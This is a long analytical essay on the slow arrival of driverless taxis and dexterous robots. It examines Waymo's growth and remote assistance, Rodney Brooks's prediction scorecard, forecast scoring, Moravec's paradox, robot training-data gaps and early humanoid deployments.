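Regulation delayed some of Waymo's expansion. California approved a wider service area of 18 counties in mid-August 2026, and Waymo opened in San Diego about two weeks later, so it was presumably ready before the approval. But the same approval covered Sacramento, which was not among the fourteen cities Waymo served that September. Regulation also doesn't fully explain the freeway pause, because California's order applied only in California and Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Before the pause, Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Some federal rules are loosening. In June the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in driverless cars,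 according to Hawkins (2026), in *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis*.

The delay between the perfect ride and the first public service looks mostly technical. Companies could already test on public roads with trained operators at the wheel, and Karpathy describes his Tesla years as reliability work. But it is hard to separate technology from caution in that period, because by RAND's arithmetic, Google could not have proved in 2016 that its car was as safe as a human driver, even if it was. A careful company would have kept operators in the cars whether or not they were that safe.

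Cost has had more effect on how fast the service has spread. In 2018 Waymo arranged to buy up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar and up to 62,000 minivans from Chrysler, so it had access to plenty of vehicles. Yet its commercial fleet had only 2,000 vehicles by August 2025, and a year later Herger put it at 3,800 or more, under 5% of what the two deals allowed. In 2025 Karpathy attributed the slow growth to the expense of equipment, maintenance and operations, which he said made the cars uneconomical.

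Hubbard's figures suggest that driving without passengers is another expense. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. Almost 48% of those miles had no passenger, up from 41%. Perhaps the fleet grew faster than demand, or Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas, or the freeway pause left cars badly placed. Empty cars also need help from the remote staff, because requests for help rise with miles driven rather than rides given.

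The failure of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows what Waymo had to be cautious about. Investors once valued Cruise at $30 billion, and in 2023 it had 400 vehicles in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona. That year a conventional car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged the person for tens of feet. Brooks writes that the company was not entirely open about its safety problems, including this one. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it for good in December 2024.

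*Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* treats the closure as a sign that Cruise did not consider the technology solved. That may be so, but Waymo kept expanding in the same city, so the closure is better evidence that one serious crash, badly handled, can put a robotaxi company out of business. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and Apple and the start-up Argo also gave up. Waymo's schedule therefore shows how long the most successful US company took, and a typical entrant never got that far.

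### Whether this counts as driverless

Reimer says of Waymo, "It is not autonomous driving." He calls it highly automated, with many people behind the scenes. Karpathy finds the empty driver's seat a little deceiving because he thinks the companies have moved the human out of sight instead of removing them. He admitted, though, that he knows nothing specific about how Waymo works. Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about their remote staff and wants them to be honest about their "reliance on human help". Waymo answers that its remote staff only give advice, and that an outside auditor found its cars autonomous by the industry's standards.

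The staffing figures rule out the strongest suspicion, that people are secretly driving the cars. In February 2026 the fleet was covering more than four million miles a week. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that means about 950 cars were moving at any moment, or 14 for each agent on duty, which is too many for one person to steer. The definition of Level 4 also doesn't forbid cars from getting advice from people. What happened during the power cut is harder to reconcile with Level 4's requirement of a safe stop, because a car stopped in the middle of a dark intersection is not entirely safe.

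The length of the wait after Karpathy's perfect ride depends on the definition of self-driving. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, prefers to ask only whether the car needs a human behind the wheel, and by that test the wait was about six years. Brooks is stricter and does not accept cars that rely on remote help. Karpathy, also stricter, reserves "self-driving" for a world in which people no longer bother to get a driver's licence, which is what Urmson wanted for his son in 2015. By that definition, the wait has lasted twelve years so far.

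## Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecard

Besides collecting other people's failed promises, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions of his own on 1 January 2018, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) starts from the observation that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works.

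By then he had worked in AI and robotics for 42 years. He had directed the AI laboratory at MIT and founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company supplies warehouse robots. In his 2022 review, Brooks asked whether he could be unbiased after so long in the business, and answered, "Probably not."

Brooks tried to keep to subjects he understood. At the end of 2017, with Bitcoin above $12,000, he almost predicted when its price would fall to $200. He left the prediction out because he had no expertise in the subject, and now lists it as something he nearly got wrong. His IEEE Spectrum article *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success* argues that people can forecast technologies that build on a large body of earlier work with some confidence, but that wholly new ideas are much harder to judge.

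### Labels and colours

Brooks uses three labels for his predictions. "No earlier than" a year means the event will not happen before that year, "by" a year means it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. Some predictions have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date, so the event has to fall between them.

*Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), the first of the reviews, gave each verdict a colour. Green means Brooks was right, red means he was too pessimistic because the event came sooner than he had allowed, and blue means he was too optimistic because the event missed its "by" date. A prediction could turn green without the event happening. For example, "no earlier than 2019" turned green on 1 January 2019 if the event had not happened by then. Brooks used a paler blue for "no earlier than" predictions that had turned green but still had not come true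 years later.

Brooks did not accept the 2020 pandemic as an excuse for the dates that optimists missed, because he had assumed in his own forecasts that unexpected events would cause delays.

In January 2025, Brooks (2025) added a category called "hemming and hawing". It covers developments that resemble what he said would take much longer but fall short of what everyone had expected, usually because people are helping out of sight. Flying cars are another of his examples. In 2018 the term meant a vehicle that could drive on roads and fly, but companies now use it for small electric helicopters without wheels.

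### Results by the middle of 2026

Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, retired the long tables in July 2026 in favour of short yearly updates. He also gave early verdicts on seven predictions with dates from 2026 to 2028. That left 19 open, five of them labelled "not in my lifetime" and none due before 2030. These are some of the main entries on driving, robotics and AI:

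| Prediction | Date | Outcome by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | No earlier than 2021 | None exists; Brooks thinks he was too optimistic |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Brooks counts himself right |
| Such services in ten major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Right; Waymo served three cities at the end of 2024 |
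| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Called early as right |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | No earlier than 2032 | Disputed |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | First date called early as right; second "in grave danger" |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Called early as right; the share in 2025 was under 8.5% |
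| Investors want more from a start-up than "X + Deep Learning" | No earlier than 2021 | Happened sooner; Brooks admits he was too pessimistic |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Brooks counts large language models |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Brooks thinks he was too optimistic |
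| A robot that gets around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026 | None that Brooks accepts |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Called early as right |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration; second date called early as right |
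| A robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

Brooks concluded in January 2026 that his predictions had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic overall. One example is his date of 2027 for electric cars to reach 30% of sales, which someone once cited as proof that he was a pessimist whose views on driverless cars could not be trusted. Brooks replied in 2022 that the share would have to double four times in seven years to get from 1.7% in 2020 to 30%. By 2025 it had doubled a little over twice. Technology was not the obstacle, since 89% of new cars sold in Norway in 2024 were fully electric, a lead Brooks attributes largely to the country's taxes on petrol cars.

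Most of the early verdicts look safe. For taxis in 50 cities, Brooks expected Waymo to go from five cities to ten during 2026, and did not see how it could then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo reached fourteen by September, but it would still have to more than triple that number in a year to reach 50. He had seen no robot dependably perform even one task in the care of elderly people, such as helping someone out of bed. On parcel delivery, he remembers a 2019 film in which a humanoid robot climbed out of a van and left a package on a doorstep, and he thinks engineers have made little progress since. Today's food-delivery robots still need one person to load them, another to unload them and a third to take over remotely when they get stuck.

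One early verdict was that Brooks had been wrong about space tourism. He had expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies in the business had stopped flying while it built new vehicles, and the other announced a two-year pause in January.

Brooks has also questioned whether he deserves credit for correctly predicting that some things would not happen soon when nobody was attempting them. In 2022 he noticed that nobody was working on special freeway lanes for driverless cars, or on garages where cars park themselves, although he thought both were achievable within a few years.

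### The taxi that may have come eight years early

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service "looks and feels like this in San Francisco, 8 years earlier than I predicted". Under the colour rules, he should have marked the prediction red, but he did not because people assist the cars remotely.

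He also doubts that riders can freely choose where the car stops. Waymo sometimes drops him half a block from his house, even in the rain. In August 2026 a car left him somewhere other than his home, even though he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News thread posted by calvinfo, one commenter accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering". The commenter noted that in 2024 Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement, an event that California requires companies to report. Another commenter, who claimed to have worked on such systems, replied that a disengagement means a return to manual control and that remote advice does not count. The first commenter conceded that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not qualify as Level 4.

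An earlier Hacker News thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), was harsher. The writer Gwern called the criticisms of Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty" and complained that Brooks dwelt on trivial mishaps and on Tesla. Gwern argued that whether driverless cars exist depends only on the best one. Another commenter predicted that Brooks would still claim to be right if Waymo's cars needed help only once every thousand miles. One defender replied that a car operated by humans is not driving itself in any sensible sense.

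Brooks set this condition before Waymo succeeded. In January 2019, when Waymo still had safety drivers, he wrote that "truly driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, refused to count Waymo's service in Chandler, Arizona, because a remote safety driver watched every ride. He also objected that Chandler was only the 84th largest US city, that Waymo had approved the riders in advance, and that the cars did not run in the rain. He still refused to count the service a year later, when it had opened to the public.

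That defence works better for remote driving than for remote advice. Waymo's remote staff only advise the cars, so they are not operating them in the ordinary sense. Brooks can reasonably reply that the cars depend on human judgment in odd situations. In November 2025 he stood in the road outside his house to stop an empty Waymo from squeezing past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back. The Waymo tried three times. He infers that it then requested remote help and a person told it where to go.

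How often the cars need human help matters more than whether they ever need it. In 2025 Brooks cited reports of human input every one or two miles, and a year later he wrote that people believed it was every few miles. California's figures work out to one stop for help every 200 miles, or about eight hours of driving at 25 miles an hour, though they would leave out any advice given to a moving car. The cars easily pass the test that his critic on Hacker News proposed.

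Brooks has since relaxed the condition for a different prediction, about whether taxis would reach 50 cities before 2028. He agreed to count services with remote helpers because "the world has changed out from under me", and the prediction held even with them counted. By the same standard, the 2032 entry would be wrong by eight years. That verdict is probably fairer, because the entry compares the service with Uber and Lyft, and by 2024 a passenger in San Francisco could use Waymo in much the same way.

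### Dates that reward lateness

A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens early, so it still counts as right if the event comes decades late or never. One commenter in the *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* thread gave the example of predicting that flying cars would be in widespread use no earlier than 2025, which would be true even if they arrived in 2060. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2049" beside every technology would have an excellent record for a long time without telling anyone anything useful. Brooks meant the paler blue to deal with this, but he decides when to use it.

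Such a prediction is more informative when other people publicly expect the event sooner. Another commenter defended Brooks on these grounds, calling his dates counter-predictions to the confident promises of 2017. When Brooks wrote, nuTonomy, for example, had promised robotaxis in ten cities by 2020, which his date of 2025 for ten US cities contradicted. Anyone who had planned around his dates for driverless taxis instead of the executives' would have done better. Predictions that also have a "by" date are more useful still, because they fail if the event comes either too early or too late, but he made fewer of them.

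Like the executives, Brooks gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his predictions. To make the taxi prediction scorable, he would have had to do three things in 2018:

- Define the event, for example as a service that any member of the public can use in one of the 20 largest US cities, with nobody else in the car and remote staff who may advise it but not steer it.
- Give a probability for each of several dates.
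- Name someone else as the judge.

Suppose a sceptic and an optimist had each given probabilities for the end of 2020 and the end of 2024. With invented numbers, their average Brier scores (lower is better) would be:

| Forecaster | Chance by end of 2020 | Chance by end of 2024 | Score if Waymo's 2024 service counts | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 2% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.01 |
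| Optimist | 60% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.59 |

Which forecaster wins depends on whether Waymo's cars count as self-driving. If they do, the optimist comfortably beats the sceptic, despite being wrong about 2020. If receiving remote advice disqualifies them, the sceptic scores almost perfectly and the optimist would have done better by answering 50% to every question. A judge who defines "self-driving" after seeing the result can therefore choose the winner.

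Probabilities would also have made it easier for Brooks to admit a mistake. Nine of his other driving predictions have "no earlier than" dates that have passed or that he has called early, and by his reckoning all nine held. Suppose he had given each of the ten events a 10% chance of coming early. If only the free-choice taxi did, his average score would be:

(9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09

That is the score a well-calibrated forecaster should expect after giving each of ten events a 10% chance. Ten predictions about closely related technologies are too few to show that he was well calibrated. But conceding the taxi prediction would not have hurt his record, even though it looks like a failure on a scorecard that marks predictions only as right or wrong.

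### Marking one's own work

Brooks was more lenient about the "next big thing" in AI. In his 2018 entry, he required it to go beyond deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks that had dominated the field since 2012. In January 2022 he saw only candidates derived from deep learning, including transformers, the design behind today's large language models. He wrote that he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade" if the field produced nothing else. After ChatGPT made language models famous, he counted them as fulfilling his prediction.

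Brooks has some grounds for this. He predicted that the next big thing would come from work already published, and the main paper on transformers had appeared in June 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea the next big thing would be language models. But he describes these models as built on top of deep networks with many more layers, and a critic on Hacker News called the prediction clearly false for that reason. The critic is right by the standard Brooks set in 2022.

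Commenters made a similar complaint about his home robot entry. He does not count small four-legged robots that scramble over clutter, because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing else useful, but the original entry did not require safety around children or other uses. Others in the *2026 Predictions Scorecard* thread thought his reading was natural, since a robot that scrambles over clutter is not navigating around it.

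Outside readers also catch simple errors. Brooks wrote that the largest number a quantum computer had factored was 35 bits long, which would put it in the tens of billions. A commenter checked his source and found that the number was 35, which is six bits long. Brooks's tables also have a small discrepancy in the date for the first limited taxi service. The reviews from 2019 to 2021 give 2022, but those from 2022 on give 2021, although Brooks writes that he has never changed that column. This looks like a copying mistake and does not affect the verdict.

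The inventor Ray Kurzweil's record suggests how much a forecaster's score can depend on who assigns it. In 1999 he published predictions about 2009. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of them and judged 127, or 86%, to be correct or essentially correct. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to assess the same predictions, and a little over 40% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Brooks is more sceptical about technology than Kurzweil, but both interpreted their own wording years later, knowing which reading would make them right. One commenter suggested that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put it on a third-party forecasting site such as Metaculus.

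### Five predictions for the next decade

In March 2025 Brooks made five further predictions, covering 2026 to 2035. They describe what will or will not happen during the decade, without dates for particular events. In the one on humanoid robots, he expects their dexterity to remain "pathetic" beside that of human hands. The others are:

- Successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly, mainly for materials science and physics.
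- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether driverless cars succeed in the US, and the rate of human intervention will determine whether they make money.
- Researchers will try new kinds of artificial neuron, with no clear winner by 2036.
- Language models will need a lot of machinery around them to keep them "boxed in", and the ability to explain which data led to an answer will be key.

These predictions will be even harder to score, because reasonable judges could disagree about what counts as pathetic, key or a clear winner. The driving prediction is more specific, and some evidence already counts against it. Brooks wrote that apart from Waymo and Zoox, "No one else matters." Tesla has since begun carrying passengers without a monitor in eight metropolitan areas, and in July 2026 Brooks found that Zoox was still not really available to the public. Waymo remains far ahead of both.

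Brooks's emphasis on human intervention is also open to question. One commenter on Hacker News guessed that the cost of buying and maintaining the cars matters more, and estimated that Waymo's Jaguars cost over $150,000 each.

### Four time scales

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, explained in August 2026 why he expects delays. He thinks people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

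1. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. A gold rush may follow, with major improvements every six months or so.
2. Hype can grow within months. In mid-2025 he saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, and a year later nearly every AI advertisement was about them.
3. Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
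4. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of deployment at scale.

His example for the first scale is language models, which he traces from a 1943 model of the neuron through a better version in 1960 and the success of deep learning in 2012. His example for the third is the Linux operating system, which dates from 1991 but was adopted by Microsoft only in 2012. Self-driving cars are an example of both. He attended a talk about Dickmanns's driverless van in 1987, first rode in one of Google's cars in 2012, and still considers the number of robotaxis tiny compared with the number of cars.

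The distinction is useful, but the durations are less convincing because they depend on which start and end dates he chooses. Language models took about 80 years if the idea dates from 1943, but only about six if it dates from the 2017 paper on transformers. Microsoft's acceptance of a competitor's system is a late end date for Linux.

A reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to 10 years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied that the reader was making the mistake of thinking "this time is different", as people had in all his examples. He offered no evidence about whether the cycles had shortened. His own scorecard shows that deployment is not always slow. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his predictions, and eight years later the total was 582. Brooks called that growth phenomenal and admitted he had not foreseen it.

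His warnings about a collapse in AI have done less well. In January 2024 he wrote that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). Two years later he called the hype the craziest he had seen in 50 years. The 2024 warning does not count against him, because he gave no date or probability.

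The scorecard is also a poor test of his views on AI that works only through software. Of its 14 predictions about robotics and AI, five are about what researchers, journalists or investors would come to think, and six require robot hands or a whole robot. Only two, the conversational agent and an AI system with the continuous existence of a mouse, describe what a program should be able to do. In 2019, after an AI program beat a professional at StarCraft, a reader asked why he had left out video games. Brooks answered that such results meant "diddly-squat for the advancement of AI". In January 2025 he wrote that AI was not on the verge of replacing scientists or eliminating coding jobs, but gave no dates. He made no prediction in 2018 about when AI would prove an important open theorem, so his record cannot show whether his date for that would also have been too late.

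## Robot hands, humanoid robots and Moravec's paradox

Most of Brooks's predictions about what robots will do depend on hands, and skill with hands may be a very different problem from skill at reasoning. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic case for this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, observing that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts, but that nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive the world and move around in it. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, a company that trains AI models to control robots, notes that the computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s needed a person to move its pieces. So did the program that beat the world champion at Go twenty years later.

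Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. In passages quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience surviving in the world. He called abstract thought "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this account, algebra is hard for people because their species is new to it, and it may be easy for a machine without that history.

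Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argued that a skill's evolutionary age alone is not enough to make it hard for machines to replicate. Communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He proposed that a skill will be hard to replicate if it is old and being better at it gave a large advantage in survival and reproduction. Vision and muscle control meet both conditions.

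Erdil also argued that evolution cannot have stored these skills in the genome. By his estimates, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the connections in a brain about 100 terabytes, which is 250,000 times as much. Evolution must instead have refined the brain's design and the way it learns. That would explain why a child learns to handle objects in a few years. AI developers have no learning method as good, so they have to compensate with more data, and there is very little data on how hands handle objects.

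The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and rate how hard each one is for people and for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices. AI researchers ignore the first group as boring and the second as hopeless, so they mostly discuss tasks on which people and machines differ. Suppose 100 tasks divide evenly among the four combinations of easy and hard, so that difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for AI. If researchers leave out the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 50 fit the paradox perfectly.

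This is a good objection to the paradox as a law about all tasks. It is a weaker objection to the narrower observation that robots' manual skills have lagged behind AI's mathematics and programming, which anyone can check without a theory. But Narayanan also considers it "false comfort" to assume that robotics will improve slowly, because people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, until deep learning suddenly improved its performance around 2012. Most of the ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published his book.

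### Why hands are so difficult

Unlike a driverless car, which tries not to touch anything, a robot hand has to touch objects to be useful. The result of that contact depends on friction, slipping and tiny changes of shape, often at points that the hand hides from the camera. Goldberg (2025) writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

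Engineers have worked on robot hands since at least 1961, when a doctoral student at MIT used a computer-controlled arm to stack blocks. Brooks wrote in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Suction cups are the other common choice. Laboratories have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

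Brooks thinks the main thing missing is touch. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand.

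The videos show one person who had learned the task with a sense of touch and then lost that sense. One reader objected that a machine could learn the same task from other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks replied that he did not dispute this. He was criticizing the plan, which he attributed to Tesla and the start-up Figure, to teach robots dexterity from ordinary video of people working.

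Supporters of that plan point out that AI learned to transcribe speech, label images and write by finding patterns in huge amounts of data. Brooks answers that engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Touch has no equivalent, because nobody has worked out how to record, store and replay it.

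Another reader pointed out that sceptics had once made a similar argument about language. They thought a program could not master words without experience of what they refer to, and language models proved them wrong. That is a fair reason to doubt any claim that a kind of data can never be enough. Still, video doesn't show how hard a hand grips, and a robot has to produce that force. A hand lifting a full carton can look just like one lifting an empty carton, even though it grips harder.

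Humanoid robots also have to walk safely near people. Today's machines keep their balance with powerful motors, and when one falls, its legs can hit a bystander hard. The apparent safety of small humanoids doesn't carry over to larger ones. Doubling every dimension makes a robot eight times as heavy, and it falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized robot while it walks. A reader who seemed to work for Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, replied that a two-year plan for a robot that could safely leave its fenced-off work area was conservative. Brooks told the reader not to expect it soon.

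Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are coming. His argument against learning from video alone does not depend on that interest. He also thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, but this forecast is harder to check because he bases it on a personal rule about how long technologies take.

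### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that robots had about 100,000 times less training data than large vision-language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train one of these models. Robots need a different kind of data, which pairs video with the commands sent to the robot's motors, and the largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year's worth.

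People produce most of this data by remotely guiding a robot through a task over and over. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said that eight hours of this work produces only eight hours of data. At the 2025 rate of collection, closing the gap would take another 100,000 years.

Companies can hire more operators, though. The calculation is simple:

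100,000 years × 8,760 hours a year = 876 million hours

Recording 2,000 hours a year each, 10,000 operators would need about 44 years, and 100,000 would need a little over four. In either case, wages at $20 an hour would come to about $17.5 billion, before the cost of the robots. That is a huge sum for robotics, but it suggests that money is a bigger obstacle to closing the gap than time. The data would also have to cover varied tasks, because recordings of towel folding would teach a robot little about plumbing.

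Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg suspects they need more. Erdil's account of the brain suggests that robots with a better learning method could need far less, since children learn physical skills without 100,000 years of practice.

Simulation works well for teaching robots to walk or do backflips, but it is unreliable for teaching them to handle objects because programmers cannot model friction and contact accurately enough. YouTube's roughly 35,000 years of video could also serve as training data, but computers cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat image.

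Goldberg's preferred solution is to put robots to work on narrow jobs and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. Waymo improves its cars in the same way. Robots must already be useful to collect data like this, so Goldberg wants engineers to make them useful first with conventional methods. He accepts that models trained purely on data will eventually outperform those methods, but in September 2025 he did not expect humanoid surgeons or butlers within ten years.

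### What general robot models can do

Companies that train general robot models agree that data is the bottleneck. Physical Intelligence describes Moravec's paradox as a shortage of data. People don't post instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because they already know how to do it and can't put it into words. To address this, the company trains one model on many robots and tasks, so that it learns general physical skills and needs only a little more data for each new task.

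Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had proposed a "Robot Olympics" of fifteen everyday tasks in five categories. Brooks cited them in his essay as things any eight-year-old can do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots had performed the hardest task in three of the categories. They went through a self-closing door, used a key and washed a greasy pan. Their grippers were too wide for a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool, so the robots could not do the hardest tasks in the other two categories. A vision-language model with no robot experience failed every task after the company gave it the same extra training.

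Generalist, another company in the field, followed in April 2026 with a model called GEN-1. Its successor appeared that August in Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. Physical Intelligence released its own next model, described in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), in April. These are the main results:

| Model | Test | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
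| π0.6, December 2025 | Holson's household tasks | 52% average success | Extra training for each task, with under nine hours of data for most |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | Folding boxes, packing phones, servicing robot vacuums | 99% success on each, up from an average of 64% for the previous model | About an hour of robot data for each task |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Folding laundry with a pair of industrial arms | Matched experienced human operators using those arms for the first time | No data of those arms folding laundry |
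| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | Ten short tasks, such as opening jars and zips | 59% after one demonstration; 83% after brief extra training | Demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds; five minutes of data for the extra training |

Progress within a year was quick, but a 99% success rate still leaves many failures. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, or 300 an hour, so a 1% failure rate would mean three spoiled boxes an hour. Its longest run was 1,800 blocks packed without help, but at 95% confidence the failure rate on that task could still be as high as one in 600. Generalist says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99% and that others would need more than 99% to be useful.

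Robots at fixed stations can earn money while being far less reliable than a robotaxi must be, as long as their mistakes do little harm. Spoiling three boxes an hour may be acceptable. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people help out. A business quoted by Physical Intelligence packs orders with the company's models and also keeps a remote team to step in. A robot lifting an elderly person out of bed would need to be much more reliable than these machines.

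The success rates also depend on how much people help. Given a single instruction, π0.7 only partly succeeded at cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. It did much better when someone talked it through each step. One of the researchers told BusinessGhana that an early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that half an hour spent rewording the instructions raised this to 95%. So the model could already do the task, but an ordinary customer might not have found the right wording.

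Generalist's results weaken the case that the data gap will take decades to close. GEN-1 learned its basic skills from more than half a million hours of data, or about 57 years' worth. Eight months earlier, Goldberg had put the largest robot dataset at one year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Generalist recorded people wearing cheap sensing devices and used no robot data at that stage. The result matters because people wearing these devices can collect data while doing other work, without an expensive robot.

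Generalist's success doesn't refute Brooks's narrower claim that video alone is not enough, because Generalist also recorded movements and other sensor readings. Its robots also use simple grippers, and nobody has yet shown a machine with anything like the general dexterity of a human hand.

### Humanoids in paid work

Only about 200 humanoid robots do real paid work, mostly moving plastic crates and loading parts, according to Hale's *The Jobs Humanoid Robots Are Actually Taking in 2026* (2026). Agility's Digit, for example, moves crates in a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) puts the number of factory robots of all kinds at five million, or about 25,000 for each humanoid in Hale's count.

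Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that shipments of humanoid robots quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines are in laboratories and showrooms. In July, China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reported that executives at Agibot, a Shanghai robot maker, expected the industry to move from technical trials to large-scale commercial use during the year. Sellers's report suggests that most of the machines had not made that move by late October.

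Tesla has the most ambitious targets, for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Elon Musk has spoken of $30 trillion in revenue from it. In September 2026, Tiarsmith reported in *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week* (2026) that Tesla still could not get the hands to work. Schurman gave a nearer target of 1,000 a week in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (2026). Two weeks later, Tesla announced that production had begun in Fremont, California, calling it an "Early Ramp" and giving no output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

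EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reported in early December that Musk now expects large-scale production of the Optimus robot around the last quarter of 2027, on a line meant to build a million a year. A thousand a week would be about 5% of that capacity. Musk's record on robotaxis is a reason to expect a later date. Even if Tesla builds the robots on time, production figures will not show whether they can do useful work, which depends on the hands.

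The number of working humanoids could still grow quickly. If it quadrupled every year from 200, it would pass five million in a little over seven years. One year of growth in shipments is weak evidence for such a trend, especially when most of the machines shipped are not working. The definition of a humanoid may also change, as the definition of a self-driving car did. Brooks expects plenty of "humanoid" robots in fifteen years, but thinks many will have wheels instead of feet and grippers instead of hands.

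### What slow robots imply about software

If Moravec was right, slow progress in robotics is no reason to expect slow progress in reasoning, programming or research. On his account, perception and movement are harder to automate than mathematics or software because evolution refined them for much longer. Driving also relies heavily on perception and movement, so the same explanation covers much of the delay to driverless cars.

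In December 2024, Erdil drew the opposite conclusion from the paradox. He expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, and much of software engineering before it replaced car mechanics, plumbers or surgeons. The order of events since then fits his forecast well. Williams notes that in November 2026 a mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, while the best general robot models were folding boxes and opening jars.

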